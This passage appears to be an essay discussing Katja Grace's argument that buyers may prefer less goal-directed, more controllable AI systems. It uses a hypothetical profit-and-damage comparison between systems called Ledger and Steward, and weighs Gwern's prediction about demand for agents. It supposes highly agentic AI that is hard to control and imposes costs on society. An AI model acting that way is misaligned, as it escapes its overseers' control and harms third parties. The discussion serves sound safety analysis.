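Grace expects buyers not to want the most goal-directed systems if those are hard to control. A buyer who can't describe exactly what they want may get better results from a weak pseudo-agent, like the tidying machine built from reflexes. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try unexpected ways of helping the company succeed.

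Suppose a system like Ledger would earn its owners 100 but cause 60 in damage, of which the owners would pay 30. A system like Steward would earn 80 and cause 10 in damage, of which they would pay 5. The owners would choose Steward, by 75 to 70. If they paid for only 10 of Ledger's damage, they would choose Ledger, by 90 to 75. Steward would still be better for society as a whole, by 70 to 40. This illustrates Grace's warning that buyers may choose more agency than is good for society, even though they have reasons to stop well short of a maximizer.

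Leading AI models in 2026 commonly work as agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI labs are making them more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. That supports Gwern's prediction about the demand for agents. But a customer may want an agent to repair software today and arrange freight tomorrow, dropping each task once it is done. Relay would suit that customer better than Ledger. Showing that buyers favour definite final goals would require comparing their choices between equally capable agents that act differently when the instructions leave a question open.
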